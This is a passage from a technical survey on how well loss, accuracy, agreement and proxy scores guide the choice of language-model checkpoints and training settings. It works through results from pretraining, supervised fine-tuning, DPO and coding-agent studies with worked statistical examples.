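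Wen and colleagues also looked for a measurement of the network that could replace the probes. They tried several measures of complexity, computed from the network's internal activity or from its gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. For each measure, they used whichever layer gave the best result, and the average correlations with probe accuracy were between 0.35 and 0.56. A random measure reached 0.4 when its layer was chosen the same way.

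One of these measures, the overall size of the gradients, is closely related to the trace that Liu and colleagues used for flatness. Larger gradients went with better answers in every layer on some probes, and with worse answers in every layer on others. Wen and colleagues measured gradients on probe questions instead of pretraining text, so their results don't directly test the earlier theory. They do suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on results from artificial grammars to choose the flattest checkpoint of a real language model. The later section on choosing without deployment data covers related measures, such as free energy and the density of good solutions.

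### Large and small differences in loss

The studies that support pretraining loss as a predictor of later performance mostly compare different things from the studies that dispute it. Suppose a developer trains models of three sizes, using two settings at each size, and fine-tunes all six.

| Size | Setting | Pretraining loss | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 3.00 | 40% |
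| Small | 2 | 3.02 | 42% |
| Medium | 1 | 2.60 | 55% |
| Medium | 2 | 2.62 | 57% |
| Large | 1 | 2.30 | 68% |
| Large | 2 | 2.32 | 70% |

Across the six models, the correlation between loss and accuracy is −0.99. The model with lower loss is more accurate in all 12 pairs of different sizes, but less accurate in all three pairs of the same size. A developer who had already decided on the large model and used loss to choose the setting would therefore lose 2 percentage points of accuracy. A plot like the one from Du and colleagues can show a nearly perfect correlation and still not help a developer choose a setting.

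We can write the accuracy of model $i$ as

$$M_i = a - b L_i + e_i$$

where $L_i$ is its loss, $b$ is the accuracy gained for each unit of loss removed, and $e_i$ is everything about the model that affects accuracy but not through the loss. If model 1 has the lower loss, it is also more accurate only when

$$b\,(L_2 - L_1) > e_2 - e_1$$

In the table, accuracy rises by 28 percentage points from the small model to the large one while loss falls by 0.70, so $b$ is 40 percentage points per unit of loss. Setting 1's loss is 0.02 lower than setting 2's, which corresponds to only 0.8 points of accuracy. Setting 2 has an advantage of 2.8 points that doesn't show in the loss, so its accuracy is 2 points higher. Setting 1's loss would have to be at least 0.07 lower than setting 2's to make up for the 2.8 points.

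If these hidden advantages are random, small differences in loss are merely uninformative. Suppose each model's advantage is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. With $b$ still at 40, the model with the lower loss is better 61% of the time when the losses differ by 0.02, 76% when they differ by 0.05, and 99.8% when they differ by 0.20.

Random advantages can't push the figure below 50%, but Zeng and colleagues found figures of 33% to 38%. Figures this low occur when the same choice raises the loss and improves later performance. A higher learning rate did so in many of their variants, and more weight decay did so in several of Han and colleagues' models. How much a developer can infer from loss therefore depends on how the candidates differ. If they differ mainly in size or in the amount of fresh text, a clearly lower loss is good evidence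 of better later performance. If they differ in learning rate, weight decay or training objective, the candidate with the lower loss may be the worse one, and fine-tuning a few of them on the intended task is the only reliable check.

Even a large difference in loss can mislead. The chemical models got worse on many tasks over a whole run, and the OLMo checkpoints from 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens were far apart in training. The value of $b$ also depends on the task. It is zero for a test like MMLU while every candidate still scores at chance, and it can change sign once further pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune. A developer who has fine-tuned a few early checkpoints can't assume that their trend will continue to the end of the run.

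## Choosing a checkpoint during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning produces its own series of checkpoints, and the developer must choose one to deploy. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, the model trains on prompts paired with reference answers. Validation loss is then the average loss per token on reference answers held out from training.

### Given answers and generated answers

Validation loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a reference answer, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. In use there is no reference answer, so the model continues from tokens it has generated itself. If it makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, it has to start the third line from the wrong number, which never happens when the earlier lines come from the reference. The contexts in use therefore differ from those in validation, even when the questions come from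 the same source.

Fine-tuning also changes the measure of success, for example from loss to the accuracy of final answers. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many correct ways to reach it, but the reference shows only one of them. A model that reliably solves problems another way has high loss and high accuracy. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on worked solutions. After 20 passes over the training data (epochs), its perplexity on the reference solutions of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had risen to 16, but it still answered more than 70% of the problems correctly. On the GPQA science questions, perplexity rose from 4.5 after two epochs to 40.5 after ten, while accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%.

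Most of the experiments below evaluate models on the same subject matter as the training data, so their results are evidence about generated text and task scores, not about new domains.

### Three selection rules on 75 runs

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares three rules for selecting a checkpoint on 75 fine-tuning runs. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on mathematics problems or, less often, commonsense questions. Nearly all runs used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Most runs made about three passes over about 2,700 examples, and the longest made nine. Each run produced 10 to 31 checkpoints, and the median gap in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points.

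Take $n$ validation questions $x_i$, each with a reference answer made up of tokens $y_{i1}, y_{i2}, \dots$ and a correct final result $r_i$. Let $a_c(x_i)$ be the final result that checkpoint $c$ generates. The rules are:

- **Validation loss.** Choose the checkpoint with the lowest average loss over all $N$ reference tokens:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\ln p_c(y_{ij}\mid x_i, y_{i1},\dots,y_{i,j-1})$$

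- **Generated accuracy.** Let each checkpoint answer the questions and choose the one that is right most often:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[a_c(x_i)=r_i]$$

- **Checkpoint agreement.** Choose the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer, $a^*(x_i)$, among all checkpoints of the run:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[a_c(x_i)=a^*(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If six of ten checkpoints answer 12 and the other four answer 15, each of the six gets a point, whether or not 12 is correct. Agreement can therefore be computed without knowing the correct answers, like the other label-free signals in a later section.

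The researchers compared each selection rule with the simplest alternative, keeping the last checkpoint, which needs no validation data. For the 60 mathematics runs with complete records, they applied each rule using 32, 64, 128 or 256 validation examples, or all of the 305 to 313 available. They then tested the chosen checkpoints on separate questions. The table shows the difference in test accuracy from the last checkpoint, in percentage points.

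| Rule | 32 examples | 64 | 128 | 256 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | −0.75 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Generated accuracy | −0.31 | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Checkpoint agreement | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.15 |

Over all 75 runs, choosing a checkpoint by validation loss lowered accuracy by 0.76 points compared with using the last checkpoint (95% interval for the change, −1.32 to −0.22). Using ten times as many validation examples barely changed this, so sampling noise in the loss can't be the main cause. The loss still favoured the wrong checkpoints when the researchers discarded about 45% to 65% of them, with accuracy 0.57 to 0.84 points below that of the last checkpoint.

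With all the validation examples, choosing the checkpoint by generated accuracy beat choosing it by loss by 0.71 points (interval 0.25 to 1.22). The gain over keeping the last checkpoint was only 0.01 points (interval −0.33 to 0.35), so the experiment doesn't settle which of those two rules is better, though an average gain of more than about a third of a point looks unlikely. A study that left out the last checkpoint would have reported only the clear improvement over loss. Results also varied considerably across the 19 configurations, with generated accuracy doing better than the last checkpoint in 9 and worse in 10.

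Chang and colleagues had done this analysis on existing runs. For a stricter test, they fixed the procedure in advance, trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, and chose checkpoints before looking at test results. With 1,024 validation questions, checkpoints chosen by generated accuracy scored 1.05 points higher than those chosen by loss and 0.09 points higher than the last checkpoint (interval −0.06 to 0.22). Checkpoints chosen by loss scored 0.96 points lower than the last checkpoint. The pattern was the same as before, though the new runs covered only four configurations.

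The result was less clear when the researchers reused 12 of the GSM8K runs with a new set of 1,024 validation questions. The checkpoint chosen by loss scored within 0.10 points of the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.97 to 1.36. Choosing by loss is therefore not harmful in every setting.

### The luckiest of ten equal checkpoints

Generated accuracy can look much better than it is if a developer selects and reports on the same questions. Suppose ten checkpoints would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a sample of 250 questions, each score has a standard error of

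$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{250}} = 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is about 74.5%. The developer would report a gain of 4.5 points over the last checkpoint, and new questions would show no gain at all. Real checkpoints of one run get many of the same questions right, so luck affects them together. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the false gain shrinks to 2.0 points.

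Chang and colleagues call this effect same-item optimism and measured it by splitting the test questions in half. They chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and scored it on both, repeating this for 200 splits of each run's questions. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other half. Choosing by agreement doesn't use the correct answers, but it does use the particular questions, so it had a smaller version of the same problem. The checkpoint chosen that way beat the last one by 0.28 points on the first half and trailed it by 0.03 on the second.

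Noise is also why generated accuracy needs so many examples. If two checkpoints' true accuracies differ by 1 point, and on 10% of questions exactly one of them is right, a developer would pick the better checkpoint about 57% of the time with 32 questions, 71% with 313, and 84% with 1,024.

The variation in a run's scores over its last checkpoints gives a rough idea of how noisy they are. In the pretraining experiments of Heineman and colleagues, benchmarks with more of this variation also varied more between runs with different random starting weights ($R^2 = 0.82$). If the best-scoring checkpoint leads the last one by no more than this variation, the lead is weak evidence that it is better.

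### When lower loss goes with better answers

Loss tracked answer quality much better in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on each of four datasets from companies' real tasks, such as customer support and writing documentation. They trained for one epoch, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step). Another model then judged each fine-tuned model's answers to 200 held-out prompts. Among runs with the same base model, dataset and fine-tuning method, lower loss usually went with higher judged quality, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88.

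The researchers also tested whether flatness, which Liu and colleagues linked to better transfer, would improve the choice. They estimated flatness from the size of the gradients. In every group, it predicted judged quality less well than loss did, and in one group the sharper models scored higher. Among pairs of models with almost equal loss, the flatter one did better in 57% to 77% of cases. This effect is too weak to reliably improve a choice based on loss.

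The same study found the opposite when the candidates differed in number of epochs. The researchers trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while judged quality held steady or rose up to eight epochs. Using loss to decide when to stop would therefore have ended training too early for the task, even though loss was a good guide to the learning rate.

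Repeated passes over the training data make a model more confident in the kind of solution it has memorized, which raises its loss wherever the reference solution is worded differently. Agents show a similar pattern. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on another model's demonstrations, and validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs. In every run, the checkpoint that solved the most development tasks came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have reduced the success rate on these tasks by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the same tasks were used both to pick the best checkpoint and to measure its advantage.

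Longer training also weakened instruction following, which the task judge did not measure. O'Neill and colleagues tested the models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The score of one model trained on customer support fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. A developer whose users may give new kinds of instructions has a reason to stop early, but should measure instruction following directly instead of relying on loss to detect a decline.

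### Choosing settings for preference training

Loss was a poor guide again in Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Its loss on one pair is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-\beta m}\right), \qquad m = \ln\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}$$

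where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The probabilities $p$ come from the model in training, and $p_0$ from a fixed copy made before DPO. The margin $m$ is therefore the shift towards the preferred answer, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly the loss responds to it.

Losses are hard to compare when developers use different values of $\beta$, because even identical models can then have different losses. With a margin of 20, for example, the loss is 0.598 when $\beta$ is 0.01 and 0.371 when $\beta$ is 0.04.

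Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with different learning rates and values of $\beta$. They scored the results on four chat tests, graded by another model, and seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They then calculated a normalized regret:

$$\frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. Choosing the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the seven other tests, 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.53 on all eleven. A random choice would average 0.5 if scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst, so choosing by loss was about as good as choosing at random. At the smallest size, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst on the chat tests.

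Even when learning rates were compared at a fixed $\beta$, loss was an unreliable guide, and the rank correlation between lower loss and better overall scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. Each configuration had only one training run, so random variation probably accounts for part of the disagreement. The choice of configuration still mattered, since in chat comparisons between four-billion-parameter models, the best had an estimated 84.5% chance of beating the worst.

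Scoring partly trained models on the benchmarks was more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of configurations correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, so a developer could drop weak configurations early.

### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | What differed between candidates | What the loss measured | How the study judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Time spent in training | Likelihood of reference solutions | Correct final answers |
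| O'Neill and colleagues, one-epoch runs | Learning rate and batch size | Likelihood of answers that had passed the task's evaluation | The same evaluation |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Learning rate and $\beta$ | Preference for one answer over another | Eleven separate benchmarks |

In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, loss and success were unusually closely related. Another model had revised every training answer until the answer passed the task's evaluation, and the judge later applied the same criteria, so a response close to the reference was likely to score well. On a mathematics test, by contrast, any method that reaches the right number earns credit. The chat tests in the DPO study used different prompts and criteria, so that comparison also involves a change of task.

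As with pretrained models, whether loss is a useful guide also depends on the type of candidates being compared. The best evidence is the epoch experiment, in which O'Neill and colleagues kept the datasets and judges the same, but loss stopped being a useful guide once the number of passes varied. Chang and colleagues compared checkpoints over three or more passes, a range in which loss and task scores tend to diverge.

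How well the last checkpoint performs also depends on how the run ends. Chang and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily throughout each run, so the weights had settled by the end. O'Neill and colleagues tried a constant learning rate three times higher than their recommended one, and those runs ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 higher than at their best checkpoints. Keeping the last checkpoint is a reasonable default for a run of planned length with a falling learning rate, but not for one that has become unstable.

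### Perplexity and accuracy on less familiar tests

A checkpoint that does best on familiar questions may do worse on others. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned one model for ten epochs with LoRA and another with a variant called PiSSA. They chose checkpoints by perplexity or accuracy on validation questions from the training source. The familiar tests were GSM8K and MATH, whose problems were the starting point for the training data. The less familiar tests came from other collections, though the shift was still fairly mild.

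| Method | Checkpoint | Epoch | Familiar tests | Less familiar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Lowest perplexity | 2 | 51.70% | 70.56% |
| LoRA | Highest accuracy | 9 | 53.00% | 67.88% |
| LoRA | Best on less familiar tests | 1 | 51.25% | 71.32% |
| PiSSA | Lowest perplexity | 2 | 48.45% | 65.46% |
| PiSSA | Highest accuracy | 10 | 51.40% | 65.52% |
| PiSSA | Best on less familiar tests | 1 | 48.55% | 68.04% |

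On the familiar tests, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy was better than choosing by perplexity, by 1.30 points with LoRA and 2.95 with PiSSA. On the less familiar tests, perplexity was better by 2.68 points with LoRA, but the two rules were practically equal with PiSSA. Neither rule selected the first PiSSA checkpoint, which was the best on the less familiar tests. Choosing by accuracy selected the last one, which scored 2.52 points lower on those tests. Keeping the last checkpoint may therefore be a worse default when deployment questions differ from the training data, although two runs are too few to say how often this happens.

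Ruan and colleagues suggest choosing the most accurate checkpoint among those whose perplexity stays within some range. This would guard against the checkpoints with the most memorization, but they give no value for the range and don't test the rule.

In experiments on mixing training data, validation loss also predicted test scores less well when the tests differed from the validation data. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, adjusted the mix of data within two fine-tuning collections to lower validation loss. For Tulu 3, which groups its data by skill, the mixture with the lowest loss had the best average test score on two of three models and the second best on the third. For Orca, which groups its data by source, loss and test scores were unrelated, and the researchers point out that the tests were unlike the validation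 data.

In one large exception to the Tulu 3 result, the new mixture lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's perplexity on instruction-following data from 2.17 to 2.06, but the model's IFEval score fell from 65.3% to 51.2%. The researchers suspect that repeating a small set of instruction examples caused overfitting.

### Averaging checkpoints instead of picking one

A developer can also combine several checkpoints. The usual method takes the last $m$ checkpoints of a run and averages each weight separately:

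$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta_i$$

The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more computation to run. An ensemble runs all $m$ models and combines their answers by voting, which multiplies the computation by $m$.

If the checkpoints are close together, the score of the model with their averaged weights is approximately the average of their scores, so averaging smooths out fluctuations between checkpoints. The averaged model can also be better than any of the checkpoints. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and a loss of $w^2$. Checkpoints at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ both have a loss of 1, but their average, $w = 0$, has a loss of 0. This works only when the checkpoints lie around the same minimum. If they lie around different minima, their average may fall between them, where the loss is higher.

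Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested checkpoint averaging on models of up to 13 billion parameters, pretrained on Japanese, English and code. Scores in most task categories improved over the run but fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints, and larger models were no steadier. Answers to many questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the overall score had a mean of 0.477 and a standard deviation of 0.006. With one version of averaging, the mean was 0.483 and the standard deviation was 0.004.

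Averaging improved accuracy only slightly. It also made the scores steadier, partly because successive averages of 20 checkpoints share 19 of them. The steadier scores still help developers, because the result depends less on exactly when they stop training. In the OLMo3 study from the previous section, averaging five checkpoints also reduced the sudden swings but did not eliminate them.

How much averaging helps depends on the learning rate. While the rate is high, the weights keep jumping around a low point in the loss, and averaging brings them closer to it. Lowering the learning rate has a similar effect. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an Nvidia language model, found that averaging raised mean accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, but gave little benefit once the rate had fallen. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and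 English* (2026) compared 22 averaged versions with one selected late checkpoint and did not find averaging to be a decisive source of extra capability. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), however, reports that averages of the last six checkpoints, weighted towards the most recent, were consistently stronger than any one of the six, and the released model is such an average.

All of these results come from pretraining. For fine-tuning, Ruan and colleagues averaged the checkpoints from the third and tenth epochs of a LoRA run. The merged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, while the third-epoch checkpoint scored 75.6% and the tenth 76.4%. On six less familiar tests, its mean score was 61.4%, compared with 60.2% for the third epoch and 58.1% for the tenth. Merging therefore avoided the choice between the earlier checkpoint, which transferred better, and the later one, which was more accurate on GSM8K.

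That is one pair of checkpoints from one run, and Chang and colleagues did not include averaging in their comparison. Fine-tuning runs that end with a low learning rate may gain less from averaging, as pretraining runs do. Averaging needs no further training, so a developer can compare the averaged model with the last checkpoint on the same validation questions.

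## Testing a validation set against the task, and replacing it

Before relying on a validation set, a developer who has labelled examples of the deployment task can check whether validation loss ranks models as the task does. This check can use a few candidates that need little compute. Scoring every candidate on the task can take a lot of compute, for instance when the developer must fine-tune each one first, and small models may all score at chance. Developers therefore still use loss to compare hundreds of settings, or to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the results of a large training run from small ones.

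### Five candidates and ten pairs

The test has four steps:

1. Train a handful of cheap candidates that differ in the same way as the real ones will, such as in learning rate. If they differ mainly in size, the loss may look like a better guide than it is, as the section on pretraining loss explained.
2. Measure each candidate's loss on the validation set.
3. Score each candidate on the labelled examples.
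4. For every pair, check whether the candidate with the lower loss also has the better task score.

Suppose five candidates give these results:

| Candidate | Validation loss | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.31 | 64% |
| B | 2.33 | 67% |
| C | 2.38 | 60% |
| D | 2.42 | 54% |
| E | 2.47 | 56% |

Five candidates make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The two measures rank two pairs, A–B and D–E, in opposite orders and the other eight in the same order. The share of pairs ranked in the same order is 80%, and Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Choosing by loss would pick A, with a regret of 3 percentage points.

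The task scores are noisy. With 500 labelled questions, the difference between two accuracies near 65% has a standard error of about 3 points, or somewhat less if the candidates tend to get the same questions right. The two disagreements are also the two pairs with the closest task scores, so testing on more questions might reverse the order of either pair. A developer can allow for this by doing a second count that includes only pairs whose task scores clearly differ. Training one candidate twice with different random seeds also helps, because accuracy varies between runs. In the *DataDecide* experiments, the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same one-billion-parameter model was up to 2 points on most tasks.

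### How much ten pairs can tell

An agreement of 80% sounds high, but a useless validation set could produce it by luck. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways. If the loss had nothing to do with the task, each order would be equally likely, and we can count how many of them agree with the task by chance:

| Agreeing pairs | Orders out of 120 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 1 | 0.8% |
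| 9 or more | 5 | 4.2% |
| 8 or more | 14 | 11.7% |
| 7 or more | 29 | 24.2% |

A worthless validation set would therefore do at least as well as the one in the example about one time in nine. The ten pairs provide less evidence than ten independent observations would, because each candidate appears in four pairs, so one unusual candidate can change four results.

A good validation set can also look poor by chance. If loss and task score follow a joint normal distribution and rank 80% of model pairs the same way in the long run, the share measured on five candidates has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so a result of 60% would not be unusual. Five candidates are therefore enough to detect a validation set that ranks models backwards, but not to tell a fairly good one from a very good one.

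Using ten candidates instead of five gives 45 pairs and lowers the chance that a useless validation set orders at least 80% of them correctly to 0.8%. It also lowers the standard deviation in the normal example to about 8 points. If ten candidates are too many to test, it is reasonable to treat agreement on nine or ten of the ten pairs from five candidates as provisional support, and a lower count as a reason to score the finalists directly on the task.

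A validation set that passes the test on small models may still fail on large ones, because the models' ranking may change with size. *DataDecide* trained models on 25 text collections and found that benchmark rankings at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better model at one billion for about 80% of pairs.

### The batch size that held-out loss recommended

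*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex's Alice AI Team, 2026), which describes the training of an open language model with 80 billion parameters, shows how much can depend on this check. The team used scaling laws to choose the learning rate and batch size. It trained models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters on 100 to 600 billion tokens, fitted a surface to the losses for each model size and number of tokens, and took the lowest point as the best setting.

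The team first measured loss in the usual way, on held-out training documents, and used the results to recommend a batch size of 16 million tokens. It then tested this recommendation with 2 trillion tokens of training. Halving the batch size to 8 million and adjusting the learning rate raised the mean benchmark score from 63.98% to 64.44%, which should not have happened if the recommended size was about right.

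The difference is small, but the results on individual benchmarks support it. The smaller batch was significantly better on ten benchmarks and significantly worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 48. If the two models were equally good, about three of the 59 comparisons would pass the team's threshold by chance, split between the two directions. But the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, and another pair of runs might have given a different gap. Since the learning rate changed along with the batch size, the test can't show which setting was wrong.

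The team next checked whether the formula or the validation data was at fault. It ranked models by validation loss and by mean benchmark score, then repeated the comparison with the loss measured on other texts. The report gives an agreement score for each text but doesn't define the score or give the number of models compared. The scores could be the percentage of model pairs that both measures rank in the same order, or rank correlations written as percentages. The table shows what each reading would imply, using Kendall's tau for the second.

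| Text used to measure loss | Reported agreement | Tau, if this is a share of pairs | Share of pairs, if this is tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% | −0.16 | 71.0% |
| Selected code | 94% | 0.88 | 97.0% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% | 0.86 | 96.5% |
| Selected web pages | 87% | 0.74 | 93.5% |

Held-out documents come last whether the 42% is a share of pairs or a correlation. A share of pairs would mean held-out loss was slightly worse than a coin toss, while a correlation would mean it was a weak guide but better than nothing.

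Changing the validation text also changed the recommended settings. For batches of 33 million tokens, the size used in the main training run, the predicted learning rate rose by about 60%, from 0.00051 to 0.00082. The higher rate is an average over several of the best replacement sets, because none was clearly best. Predictions from these sets varied noticeably, with a standard deviation of 0.00021.

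The evidence that the revised settings made a better model is weaker. In a separate comparison at 2 trillion tokens, they raised the average score from 68.6% to 69.1%. Mathematics improved by 3.3 points, but programming fell by 1.3 and general examinations by 1.0. The team compared the revised settings with its "baseline settings" but didn't say whether those had been chosen using held-out loss. A direct test would train the same model with the settings chosen using each validation set.

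The small models also didn't reveal a training instability. At the learning rate the scaling law predicted, the loss of a preliminary large run rose sharply. The team reproduced the failure in a model with fewer layers but the full width, and fixed it by penalizing very large internal values. Good rank agreement among small models therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

### Why a replacement set needs a second test

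Part of the replacement sets' high agreement with benchmarks comes from how the team chose them. The team picked the code datasets because they agreed with programming benchmarks, so some of that agreement may be luck. Similarly, if ten checkpoints are equally good, the one that scores highest on a set of questions looks better on those questions than it really is.

The effect can be large when there are few models. Suppose a developer tries 20 texts that have nothing to do with the task, and ranks five candidates by their loss on each. Any one text has a 4.2% chance of ordering at least nine of the ten pairs correctly. If the 20 rankings are independent, the chance that at least one text does so is

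$$1 - \left(\frac{115}{120}\right)^{20} \approx 57\%$$

Real texts are less independent than this, because a model that predicts one kind of text well usually predicts similar kinds well too. If there were many models, luck could hardly have raised the figure from 42% to 94%, but without knowing how many there were, we can't tell how much of the rise came from luck.

It would help to measure agreement again on new candidate models, in case the chosen text happened to suit the first group. Testing on new tasks as well would show whether the text is useful beyond the benchmarks that guided the choice. This second check is particularly important for the set made of benchmark data, since a model may predict the wording of familiar benchmarks well without being good at related tasks.

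### Measuring loss on the correct answer

Replacing the validation text with something closer to the task keeps the main advantage of loss, which is that it changes smoothly as a model improves. The simplest version is the score from *Signal and Noise* in the first section, the bits per byte of the correct answer. If the answer has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and takes up $B$ bytes, the score is

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log_2 p(y_j \mid \text{question}, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

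If a model gives a 20-byte answer a total probability of 1/1,024, its loss on that answer is 10 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. The loss is computed only on the answer, so predicting the question well does not lower it.

The probability a model gives the right answer can distinguish small models that accuracy can't, such as one that gives it 2% and another that gives it 10%. *DataDecide* used closely related scores from small models to predict which of two text collections would train a better larger model. When the small models were trained with 0.01% of the larger model's compute, these predictions were correct for more than 80% of pairs on several benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval.

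The same experiments suggest that such a score doesn't always measure whether a model can identify the right answer. On five of ten question sets, the scores that worked best for small models included the total probability of all the options, right and wrong. A model can raise that total without getting better at picking the right option. For small models, the score probably reflects how familiar a model is with the subject and style of the questions, which happens to predict how well a larger model trained on the same text will do. This relation might not hold among candidates that are all familiar with the subject.

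### Scoring the decisive step of a coding task

Most of the text in a solution to a long task gives little evidence of whether a model could solve the problem. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs commands and edits programs over many steps. Base models, which have been pretrained but not trained for use, can rarely operate the tools, so nearly all of them score about zero on a full task. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) avoid this by taking recorded solutions from strong models and testing each base model only at the point where the problem was solved.

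To find that point, they replay a successful solution and run the task's automatic tests after each change to the code. Let $P_{\le T}$ be all the changes up to step $T$, and let $V$ be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The decisive step is the first code change that makes the tests pass:

$$T^* = \min\{T : V(P_{\le T}) = 1\}$$

The base model receives everything that happened before this step. The researchers then score it in one of three ways:

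- **Bits per byte.** How much probability does the model give to the recorded action?
- **Multiple choice.** Can it pick that action from four options, when the other three fail the tests?
- **Continuation.** If it writes up to $K$ continuations of its own, does at least one pass the tests?

They applied these probes to ten public base models and compared the scores with how well the finished models built from them did on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The table gives the rank correlations using recorded solutions from a separate benchmark, DeepSWE, and using those from SWE-bench Verified itself.

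| Probe | Solutions from DeepSWE | Solutions from SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Multiple choice | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Continuation, 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.906 |

The DeepSWE column is the stronger evidence, because it shows that the probes carry over to different coding tasks. Ordinary programming tests did much worse. HumanEval, in which a model writes short functions, had a correlation of −0.394 with the final results. The best ordinary test, in which a model completes code using other files in a project, reached 0.830.

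Averaging bits per byte over every step, instead of using only the decisive one, lowered the correlation from 0.964 to 0.915. With ten models, that difference amounts to a few places in the ranking, so it only modestly supports choosing the decisive step. Yu and colleagues also improved the score by leaving out text that only formats a tool call, since base models may be unfamiliar with the format.

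Bits per byte has the same weakness that average loss had on copied strings, because an edit that fails because of a single character can score almost the same as one that passes the tests. When Yu and colleagues chose among the four options by scoring each one separately in bits per byte, the correlation with final results was only 0.665. It rose to 0.867 when the model saw all four options together and could reason before answering.

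The ten base models came from several companies and differed widely in size, and each company used its own methods to finish its model. Success on such a varied group doesn't show that the probes could choose between two checkpoints of one run. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the base models in exactly the same way, and these scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. All three probes ranked them correctly when built from solutions to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. But a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six, and some probes matched the scores less well when the solutions came from other sources.

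The answers in a probe also need checking. Yu and colleagues automatically reviewed 1,682 multiple-choice questions from APTBench, an earlier benchmark for predicting the potential of base models. In 43% of them, the answer marked as correct was wrong or not the only correct one. Running the tests on every option, as Yu and colleagues did for their own questions, avoids most such errors.

### Combining many measurements of expert solutions

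A full solution contains more information than its average loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run a candidate over a solution written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. At each token they record ten quantities, such as the loss, whether the expert's token is among the candidate's five most likely choices, and how uncertain the candidate is. They then average each quantity over the solution in eight ways. If $m_t$ is the quantity at token $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight of that token, the score is

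$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weights can favour, for example, rare tokens or tokens where the candidate model's predictions are uncertain. Combining ten quantities with eight kinds of weight gives 80 scores, all computed in a single pass over the text without generating an answer.

The researchers tested these scores on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. They chose a score or combination of scores based on results from four of the benchmarks, then used it to rank the models on the other two. They repeated this for all 15 ways of leaving out two benchmarks.

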